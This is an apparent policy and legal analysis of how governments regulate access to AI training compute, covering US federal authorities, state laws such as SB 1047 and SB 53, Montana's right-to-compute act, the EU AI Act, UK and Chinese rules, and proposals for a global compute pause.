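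Using several sites at once is harder because the chips have to exchange so much data. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents, using about a trillion units of text. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per unit of text, that took 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1/1,700 of the 2023 order's threshold. Companies with fast private links between their own buildings can train much larger models this way. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, so the order's definition of a cluster as machines in a single data centre was out of date when Biden signed it or soon afterwards.

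The larger criticism of compute thresholds is that they measure the wrong thing, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result and developers can improve a model a great deal after pre-training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which cheap later improvements, such as fine-tuning or teaching a model to use tools, often helped as much as using five times the training compute, and sometimes more than 20 times. Developers can also let a finished model use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company put more of its effort into later stages.

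Some dangerous models are small. When researchers set MegaSyn, a tool for designing medicines, to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, it proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours. The 2023 order set a lower threshold for biological models to address this, but the threshold did not cover chemistry.

A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as chips get cheaper. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 45 and 148 models will have exceeded 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. If the threshold instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, they expect it would cover about 14 to 16 models a year.

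Supporters reply that a threshold identifies which models deserve a closer look, and that officials can adjust it. They also argue that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, so watching those gives everyone else time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. These are good arguments for a reporting duty, where a mistake leads to some paperwork, but weak arguments for using compute alone to decide who may train.

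The promise to keep the threshold current is harder to believe, because Commerce took three years to get from the 2021 order to a proposed rule. Researchers found that training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year up to 2024. At that rate, it would increase 64- to 125-fold in three years.

### Emergency powers

The identity checks rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). When the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, IEEPA lets him investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign person has an interest. He can also require anyone to keep records of such transactions and report on them. A customer identification rule imposes very similar requirements, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* found this use of IEEPA much less controversial than the order's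 other legal basis.

The statute doesn't cover an American developer training on American machines with no foreign party involved, so the 2023 order needed a second legal basis for domestic reports. Officials can also use the statute only to address the declared emergency. Both orders rely on an emergency declared in April 2015 over hacking, so the 2023 order had to describe its targets as models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". A president would need to declare a different emergency to address foreign customers designing pathogens.

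IEEPA also exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights would qualify. The exemption does not protect information such as a customer's name or number of chip-hours, so it is a much greater legal obstacle to a ban on sending models abroad than to an identity check.

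In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had argued that the power to "regulate" imports includes the power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts rejected this argument because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and no earlier president had claimed that power under the statute.

The ruling does little harm to identity checks because the statute explicitly mentions investigation, records and reports. It would be a serious obstacle if Commerce charged foreign customers a fee per chip-hour to raise money, or if a president claimed that "regulate" covers a general system of training permits.

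### The Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to require reports from American developers. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" in the interest of national defence, a term Congress has since defined to include many kinds of emergency. In January 2024, eight months before it proposed a public rule, Commerce announced that it had started to require reports from AI companies under this power. It did not publish the terms.

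Critics of the 2023 order said that a statute about production could not support restrictions, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum calls both arguments legally dubious, and the first is particularly weak because a duty to report does not restrict anything. The better objection is that the order used section 705 in a new way, by requiring reports indefinitely. BIS had mostly used it for one-off surveys of defence industries, the last of which on AI dates from 1994. No court had ruled on the question when Trump revoked the order.

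Other parts of the Act grant broader powers. Title I lets the president allocate materials and services, so in theory he could direct scarce chips to companies that met safety conditions. According to the memorandum, this is unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Even during the pandemic, the government used its related power over contracts to get more masks and ventilators, not to restrict production.

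Any of these powers may have lapsed. In 2019 Congress renewed the Act until September 2025, and section 705 is one of the provisions that expire unless Congress renews them. To revive the September 2024 rule, an agency would first have to show that a later extension was still in force. Because the rule would depend on such extensions, it would be a poor basis for permanent reporting.

### When an agency needs clear authority

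Both statutes are old and broadly worded, which invites a challenge under the major-questions doctrine, the requirement of clear authorisation that the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA*. The Court has used the same reasoning against a pandemic ban on evictions, a vaccination-or-testing rule for large employers and the cancellation of student debt. In each case the agency was using a general provision to do something unprecedented, costly and politically controversial. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

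Quarterly reports from at most 15 companies do not look like a major question. They cost little, companies can go on training, and section 705 expressly authorizes the president to obtain information. A training permit created by regulation would be very different, because it could stop the main project of some of the country's most valuable companies and neither statute mentions one. The Institute for Law & AI searched hard for existing powers, and its memorandum concludes that they could not support a full licensing system.

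The doctrine's reach in foreign affairs is less clear. Only three of the six justices in the tariff majority relied on it. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine does not apply where Congress has given the president power over foreign matters. A court might therefore uphold a strict rule for foreign customers even if it would strike down the same rule for Americans.

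### Customer records and the Fourth Amendment

A regulator with a valid statute must still comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. For cloud companies, the question is whether the government may require a business to keep customer records and hand them over.

*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is the best precedent for the government. A 1970 law made banks keep copies of cheques and other records, and report domestic cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. The Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that making a bank keep records was not a search, because officials still needed legal process to see them. The Court found the reporting duty reasonable even though the reports went to the government automatically, because they concerned large transactions in which the bank itself took part. Justice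 Lewis Powell joined the majority but warned that significantly extending the reporting duty would raise serious questions, because financial records reveal so much about a person's life.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) limits how the government can inspect records that it requires businesses to keep. Los Angeles made hotels record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, and keep the register for 90 days. The hotel owners challenged only the requirement to show the register to any police officer who asked or face up to six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement 5–4 because owners could not get a neutral person to review the demand before they had to comply. Police could still use an administrative subpoena, which an owner could challenge in court before complying.

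The city argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry, in which inspectors need no such permission. The Court answered that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running automobile junkyards. Renting out chips has less history of close regulation than running a hotel, so a cloud company could expect the same protection.

An identity rule that requires a provider to keep records, and lets BIS request them by subpoena, is easily consistent with both decisions. A duty to report each foreign training run above 10^26 operations resembles banks' duty to report large cash transactions. A rule requiring providers to hand over a monthly copy of every customer's file would be much harder to defend. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required home-rental platforms such as Airbnb to submit monthly data on all listings, because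 the city was collecting the data without reason to suspect any particular host.

Customers have little constitutional basis for objecting. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that people have no protected privacy in records their bank keeps about them, and in 1990 it refused Fourth Amendment protection to a foreigner after American agents searched his property abroad. The Court qualified *Miller* in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a phone company's long record of a customer's movements, but chip-hours on a bill reveal nothing so personal. Minute-by-minute data on power use and network traffic could reveal how a developer designs and trains its models, and a rule requiring that data to be sent to the government continuously would invite the objection Powell raised about bank records.

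## State laws on computing clusters and data centres, 2024 to 2026

At the end of August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required cloud companies to check their customers. A similar federal requirement was still only a proposal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, written by Senator Scott Wiener, a month later. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted since then put duties on developers, not on compute providers. States and towns have meanwhile become much more willing to regulate data centres, but because of the electricity, water and land they use.

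### The cluster check in SB 1047

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dealt mainly with developers, but one section covered anyone who operated a computing cluster. Its definition of a cluster used the same networking and speed thresholds as Biden's 2023 order but did not mention where the machines were. Unlike the federal proposal for cloud companies, the section covered American as well as foreign customers.

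The operator's duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. The operator had to have written procedures for collecting the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and for assessing whether the customer intended to train a covered model. If a customer repeatedly used that much compute, the operator had to validate the information and repeat the assessment before each use.

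The operator also had to log the internet address and time of every access. It had to keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models, but the section did not specify when it had to do so.

An analysis for a California State Assembly committee accurately called these "know your customer" requirements. A customer who openly planned to train a covered model could go ahead without anyone's approval, and the operator had to tell the state only if the attorney general asked. The records would mostly have helped an investigator find a developer that was ignoring its duties under the bill, such as writing a safety protocol before training began.

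The cost test would have weakened the check as computing became cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, the 69 million H100 chip-hours in a run of 10^26 operations cost about $138 million. If the price fell below $1.45, the same run would cost less than $100 million and no longer count, even though the number of operations in the bill stayed the same.

The fines were also small. An operator faced at most $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. A customer renting 32,000 chips at $2 an hour pays $64,000 an hour, so the largest first fine was less than an hour's rent. The attorney general could also seek a court order, which an operator would have had more reason to fear. The section applied to customers, so a company training on its own machines had no customers to check, though the duties on developers would still have covered it.

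### The veto and the answer to it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that they applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to rest on evidence.

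Senator Scott Wiener's office responded in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions, since voluntary commitments are unenforceable. Wiener said the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had done so only after it was too late to amend it. The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

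Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, but that is a reason to add rules for them, not to exempt the largest models. Judging a system's actual risks, as he preferred, also cannot replace a check on access, because no system exists yet when a customer asks for chips. He mentioned the providers of computing power only when describing the bill and raised no separate objection to making them identify their customers, but the cluster check failed with the rest of the bill.

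### Duties on developers instead

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover the security of the model's weights and the risks from using a model inside the company. Developers must publish a report on each model they release, and a large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments.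 Large developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law protects employees who report dangers and keeps SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster.

New York followed California in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which LexisNexis' *NY's New AI Safety Bill & More* (2025) described as the second such state law. According to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws*, amendments signed in March 2026 adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million. Large developers must publish their safety protocols, report incidents and register with the state.

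| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

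Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026, and its duties also fall on developers. None of the three laws requires a compute provider to find out what its customer is training.

That leaves a gap, because a well-funded start-up can rent 32,000 chips for 90 days before it has any revenue. In California it would then be a frontier developer with only the lighter duties, and officials would rely on it to identify itself. SB 1047 would have created a second record at the company renting out the chips, which has no reason to hide the customer. But SB 53 covers developers whether they rent or own their data centres, and companies that own their machines now have most frontier computing. If a state could have only one of the two, the duty on developers would be the better choice.

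### Montana's right to compute

By contrast, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), signed that April, allows government actions that restrict people's freedom to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" only if they are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test is close to strict scrutiny and much harder to meet than the rational-basis test that applies to ordinary business rules.

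The act defines its terms broadly. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and cloud services. Government actions include laws, permits, tests and conditions that restrict how an owner or the owner's "invitees" normally use these resources. A compelling interest must be of the highest order, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The act's examples include fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances caused by data centres. The act binds state and local government but not federal agencies.

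If a Montana agency or county copied SB 1047's cluster section, a court would first have to decide whether an identity check restricts the use of computing, since an honest customer could still use the chips. It probably does, because Montana's act covers conditions as well as bans. An awkward clause in the act could be read to limit its test to restrictions that infringe on rights to property and free expression. But the legislature's findings apply the same standard to "any restrictions", which supports the wider reading.

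Preventing mass-casualty weapons is surely a compelling interest. The agency would find it harder to show that the check is "demonstrably necessary". The companies that train the largest models are well known, so the agency would need evidence that unidentified customers also rent compute on this scale or soon will. A challenger would add that investigators can already subpoena billing records, which is less restrictive. The agency's best reply is that billing records may name only a shell company, and that very few customers would face the check.

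The identity and record-keeping duties would have a fair chance of surviving. The shutdown duty is more vulnerable because it covers machines that only run finished models, of any size. A rule requiring permission to train a model would very probably fail unless the agency could show that no reporting duty or safety standard would be enough.

If the Montana legislature itself enacted the check, the new statute would prevail over the 2025 act where the two conflict, because one legislature can't normally bind the next. A challenger would then have to persuade a court that the state constitution contains a right to compute, as the act's findings claim, and courts do not have to accept a legislature's reading of the constitution. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) appears in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property, and the act is likely to matter most when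 agencies or local governments impose restrictions.

The idea came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana on whose board the bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, sits, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, offers a model law with the same test in ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*. Other states have considered it, with little success so far:

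- **Ohio.** A House committee approved an amended bill, HB 392, on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The full House had not passed it by August.
- **New Hampshire.** HB 1124 went to interim study and did not become law, as Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records. The House had earlier killed a constitutional amendment, which would have bound later legislatures as Montana's statute cannot.
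- **South Carolina.** Legislators introduced a bill, H. 4657.
- **South Dakota and Idaho.** Gizmodo's *Right-to-compute laws are spreading across the US as electricity bills skyrocket* reported that South Dakota was considering a similar bill and that Idaho's had failed in committee.

Supporters present these laws as a defence against the kind of threshold SB 1047 used. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to compute explained*, imagine the government telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They write that SB 1047 moved in this direction and would have set a precedent for lower thresholds, although they concede that it targeted only the largest developers.

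The family is a poor example because SB 1047 required nobody's approval, and clusters of the size it covered contain tens of thousands of chips. The bill would have let a state agency change the threshold number of operations from 2027, but the $100 million cost minimum would have stayed in the statute. The argument about the burden of proof is better. It seems reasonable to expect some evidence from officials before they restrict a general-purpose tool, and the ordinary test for business rules doesn't require any.

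### Moratoria, grid connections and ballot measures

While legislators argued about thresholds, local governments were using their police power to pause data centre development. The supervisors of Imperial County, in south-east California, declared a 45-day moratorium in June 2026 after a public backlash against a planned million-square-foot centre. KPBS's *State senator says new data center laws will protect consumers* (2026) reported that the centre's developer, who had described the site as designed exclusively for AI, planned to ask a court for a restraining order. A legal challenge would be difficult because California lets a county adopt an emergency moratorium for 45 days and extend it to as much as two years, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2002 that a temporary building moratorium is not automatically a taking.

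Richmond, near San Francisco, has also adopted a moratorium, and Oakland was considering one in September, according to KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center regulations* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills to regulate data center industry, criticizes Trump for inaction* (2026) counted dozens of California cities and counties that had proposed or adopted moratoriums, and cited a poll in which 73 percent of residents opposed data centres in their communities. Texas paused grid-connection approvals in August. In November, voters across the country passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

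California's legislature passed seven laws rather than a statewide moratorium, and Newsom signed them on 21 September. Most of the package takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026). Three laws are meant to stop data centres' electricity costs from falling on other customers. Two require disclosures about water, and one limits exemptions from environmental review. The seventh requires operators to report their data centres' size, electrical capacity, and energy and water use to the state's energy commission.

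A state could use those reports to estimate how many chips a site can hold, but not to find out who rents them. A site's size is also a poor guide to what it is used for. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so the 32,000 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would use about 45 megawatts. According to the Los Angeles Times, most California data centres are below 100 megawatts. A site below that level could therefore house a frontier training run, while a much larger one might be used only for streaming films.

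Moratoria and energy rules therefore cannot replace an access review. They block a hospital's servers as well as an AI developer's, they leave existing sites running, and a developer turned away from one county can rent chips in another. If enough places adopted them, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive for everyone, which might slow frontier training without any review of individual training runs.

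A court would probably want clear authority from the state before it let a city planning department attach a condition on AI training to a building permit. Such a condition might require a site's operator to report any training run above 10^26 operations. Planning conditions generally have to address the effects of the land use, such as noise or traffic, and the danger from a model doesn't depend on where the chips are.

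Montana's act leaves room for ordinary siting rules, because it counts preventing nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest. Rules to limit electricity bills fit less clearly under that interest, since a higher bill is not usually a nuisance in law. Ohio may soon face the same question. The day before the Ohio House committee approved the right-to-compute bill, *Ohio lawmakers unveil data center regulations* (Trau, 2026) reported on a separate bill to regulate the growth of data centres.

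### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, most of these state laws by statute, but has so far declined to. In 2025, Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 (Built In, 2026).

That December, President Trump turned to an executive order, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a pre-emption bill for Congress. The order does not itself override any state law, so the task force still has to show in court that a law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

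According to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026), the order listed child safety and "AI compute and data center infrastructure" among subjects the federal government should leave to the states. The exemption limits what officials may propose to Congress, but not which laws the task force may challenge. It clearly covers water and electricity rules, but it is doubtful whether it covers a customer check, because "compute" could mean the use of chips or only the physical equipment.

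Tech Policy Press suggests that the threat of pre-emption helped push states to focus on child safety, data centres and consumer protection in 2026. That may be so, but voters worried about their electricity bills would have led legislators to address data centres anyway.

If a state revived the cluster check today, the task force would find little federal law that conflicts with it, since no federal statute governs who may train a model. A check aimed at foreign customers would be easier to challenge. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business in Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. The export rule of November 2026 would support a similar argument. SB 1047 treated all customers alike, so the conflict is harder to show. A challenge to a new version would more likely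 concern clusters in other states, which the 2024 definition did not exclude.

Members of Congress now disagree about how much state law to pre-empt. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier developers that she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Wiener won a House seat in November and will take office in January.

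A clause like Trahan's sets a floor, so California and New York could keep any duty stricter than the federal standard and add new ones. A clause that overrode all state rules on frontier AI would set a ceiling and end SB 53 and the RAISE Act, except for any provisions Congress copied. A floor would allow a state customer check, but whether a ceiling did would depend on the wording. A clause that displaced only duties on "developers", for example, would leave states free to regulate the companies that rent out the chips.

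## The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Like the American states with frontier AI laws, the European Union puts its main duties on developers rather than on the companies that rent out chips. It also requires developers to notify a regulator of very large training runs, which no American law now requires. The United Kingdom requires no such notice, and China concentrates its checks on the release of public services. The three can be compared by whether a developer must tell anyone before a large training run, whether anyone must approve it, and whether the state can cut off the compute.

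### Notice of a training run under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act presumes a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about half the estimate for GPT-4. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold that have comparable capabilities or impact. It can change the threshold without a new law and describes the figure as "currently under review".

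A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a provider should know. Providers reserve chips well in advance, so they should estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run starts and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. If the estimate is lower, they should keep counting during training and afterwards. The notice consists of the amount of compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider calculated it.

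The Commission may still learn of a run only after it has started. A run on 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation passes 10^25 operations in nine days, and one on 100,000 does so in three. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission "without delay", which should shorten the gap, but it doesn't require them to wait for a reply.

A provider can use test results or forecasts to argue in its notice that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider has the burden of proof, whereas in the United States a government that licenses speech has to justify a refusal. Planned safety measures are not a valid argument, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides, including testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.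 Providers must manage risk during the model's "lifecycle", which under the guidelines starts when pre-training begins.

Whether the Act applies depends on where a company offers its model, not where the chips are. A company that trains in Texas and sells in France must give notice, but one that trains in Finland and sells only outside the EU probably does not have to. The Act's definition also excludes models used only for research or development before release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows this exclusion by counting some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service the company provides to others.

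### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the office can restrict access to a model, and that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

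Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out these powers in order of severity. The Commission can ask the provider for documents. If what it receives is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and may request access to it, including its source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

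The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the questions concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Other questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents.

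These powers don't cover access to chips. Restricting a model's availability stops its release or sale, not its training. The Commission might argue that reducing a risk can include pausing a training run, since its guidelines count pre-training as part of a model's life. But the Act lets it demand such measures only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and that would be difficult to establish with a half-trained model. The demand would also go to the developer, and the Act doesn't empower the Commission to order a cloud company to disconnect a customer.

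Enforcement also depends heavily on what developers report. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argued that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute. This criticism is fair, because if a developer says that its run took 9 × 10^24 operations, the Commission has no separate record from the data centre to check that figure against. California's vetoed cluster check would have created such a record.

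### A cloud law without customer checks

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would not fill that gap. The Commission's article-by-article summary lists no duty on cloud companies to identify customers who train models or to report what those customers do. Parliament and the member states could still add one, but the proposal's purpose is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by limiting permit decisions to 12 months in designated zones.

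The proposal would assess cloud companies, not their customers. Three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the European market, and the Commission worries that foreign governments could demand data or disrupt services. The proposal would therefore grade cloud services on four levels of independence and require public bodies to buy services that meet at least the lowest. It would also direct public compute to "frontier AI priority projects" in which at least three member states pool computing time. As with EuroHPC, this review would determine only who gets public help and would not restrict who may train.

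### How a developer could challenge EU rules

The EU has no general police power, so each law needs a legal basis in the treaties. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that improve the internal market. Its rules on some uses of biometric data rest on Article 16, which covers data protection. Like the US commerce power, Article 114 has limits. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising because much of the ban did little to remove obstacles to trade.

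Supporters of an EU training permit could argue that 27 national permit systems would divide the market. This argument would be convincing for models sold across Europe, but less so for a model that nobody intends to sell there. The EU treaties also leave national security to the member states, so the EU could not easily defend a permit on security grounds alone.

A challenger would also invoke proportionality, which Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union requires. A measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary, and impose no burdens out of proportion to its benefits. Judges usually give the EU legislature wide discretion and annul a law on this ground only if it is manifestly inappropriate. They may review a law more strictly if it limits a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as the freedom to conduct a business.

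The duty to notify would almost certainly survive a legal challenge, since it is a light burden and delays nothing. A permit requirement would be easier to challenge, because a developer could argue that notice followed by testing would achieve the same result. The Commission's best answer would be that testing a finished model comes too late if thieves have already copied it. A company that only wants to overturn a decision about its own model normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul it.

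### The United Kingdom's missing bill

British developers do not have to notify the government of a training run or get approval for one, whatever its size. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models. By autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do so, or proposed a compute threshold for training, customer checks by cloud companies, or training permits.

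The British government has said much more about building compute than about restricting it. Its *Compute Roadmap* of July 2025 forecast that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030. The AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests leading models with their developers' agreement, sometimes before release.

UK ministers could also affect access to compute through the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them block deals that threaten national security. The Act covers rights to use equipment or technology as well as the purchase of companies. In 2022, ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese firm. A foreign customer's long lease of dedicated chips might fall under the Act. Ordinary cloud rental is a poor fit because the customer buys a service and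 gains no rights over a particular machine.

In an emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations that can prohibit activities or requisition property. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse within 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers could probably use this power to shut down a data centre, but they would first have to show a threat of serious damage that existing law could not deal with. The power therefore could not serve as a routine check on training.

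The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would regulate the security of large data centres and let ministers give them directions on national-security grounds. As introduced, it addressed attacks on computer systems and failures in them, not what customers use them to train.

### Registration and state direction in China

China's main check comes when a company offers an AI service to the public. The country's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this requirement broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Registration works much like a release permit, because a company that launches without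 it risks being ordered to stop.

The tests for registration concern content more than dangerous capabilities. A technical standard from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. Under the standard, developers should also reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. But officials check compliance when the company applies to offer the service, not before training. The Interim Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China.

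China's trial rules on research ethics from December 2023 can require approval before training. An ethics committee must approve certain projects before they start, and outside experts must review the most sensitive ones. These include developing models that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes, which could describe a large language model. However, the committee often belongs to the developer, and no compute threshold triggers the review, so the process is closer to Stanford's ethics panel than to a state training permit.

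In 2023, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would go further by requiring a licence to develop any AI that appears on a government "negative list". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also cites discussions in policy circles as a sign that China may be considering compute thresholds. Neither the licence requirement nor a compute threshold has become law.

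The Chinese state has much more direct influence over computing centres. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme set up eight regional hubs in 2022, and officials wanted them to account for at least 60% of new computing capacity by the end of 2025. State-owned telephone companies run many data centres, and private operators need telecoms licences. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had ordered state-funded data centres that were less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them.

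A government with that much control could stop most domestic training runs without a special AI statute, usually by acting as an owner, funder or licensing authority. This influence doesn't extend to Chinese companies' chips abroad, where American export rules matter more.

### Proposals for a worldwide permit or pause

A developer that dislikes one country's rules can train in another, so some researchers want a worldwide limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training above an agreed threshold. Countries would control chip production and exports, keep a global register of chips, and check who buys and uses them. The chips would also enforce the limit. They might stop after a set number of operations, need a renewable digital licence to keep working, or connect only to a fixed group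 of other chips so that nobody could assemble a larger cluster.

Tests of finished models may miss dangers nobody has thought to test for, so Al Ramiah and colleagues favour acting before training. They prefer compute as the trigger and would use capability tests only to adjust the threshold. If a new model matched an older one with half the operations, an expert panel could lower the threshold.

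That adjustment leads to the most serious objection. If algorithms keep improving at their estimated past rate, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23 after three years to hold capabilities constant. About 200 H100s can perform that many operations in 90 days, so a system designed to monitor a few giant data centres would soon have to monitor universities and medium-sized companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute largely accepts this in a 2025 draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any group of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

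The technical controls are another weakness. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some, particularly changes to hardware, are not ready to deploy, and the chips already in data centres would lack them. Governments would also hesitate to depend on chips that stop working unless a foreign or international body renews a licence. The proposal takes nuclear and chemical weapons agreements as models, but advanced chips have far more civilian uses than weapons-grade uranium, and an inspector cannot tell from a chip alone whether it will be used to forecast the weather or train a frontier model.

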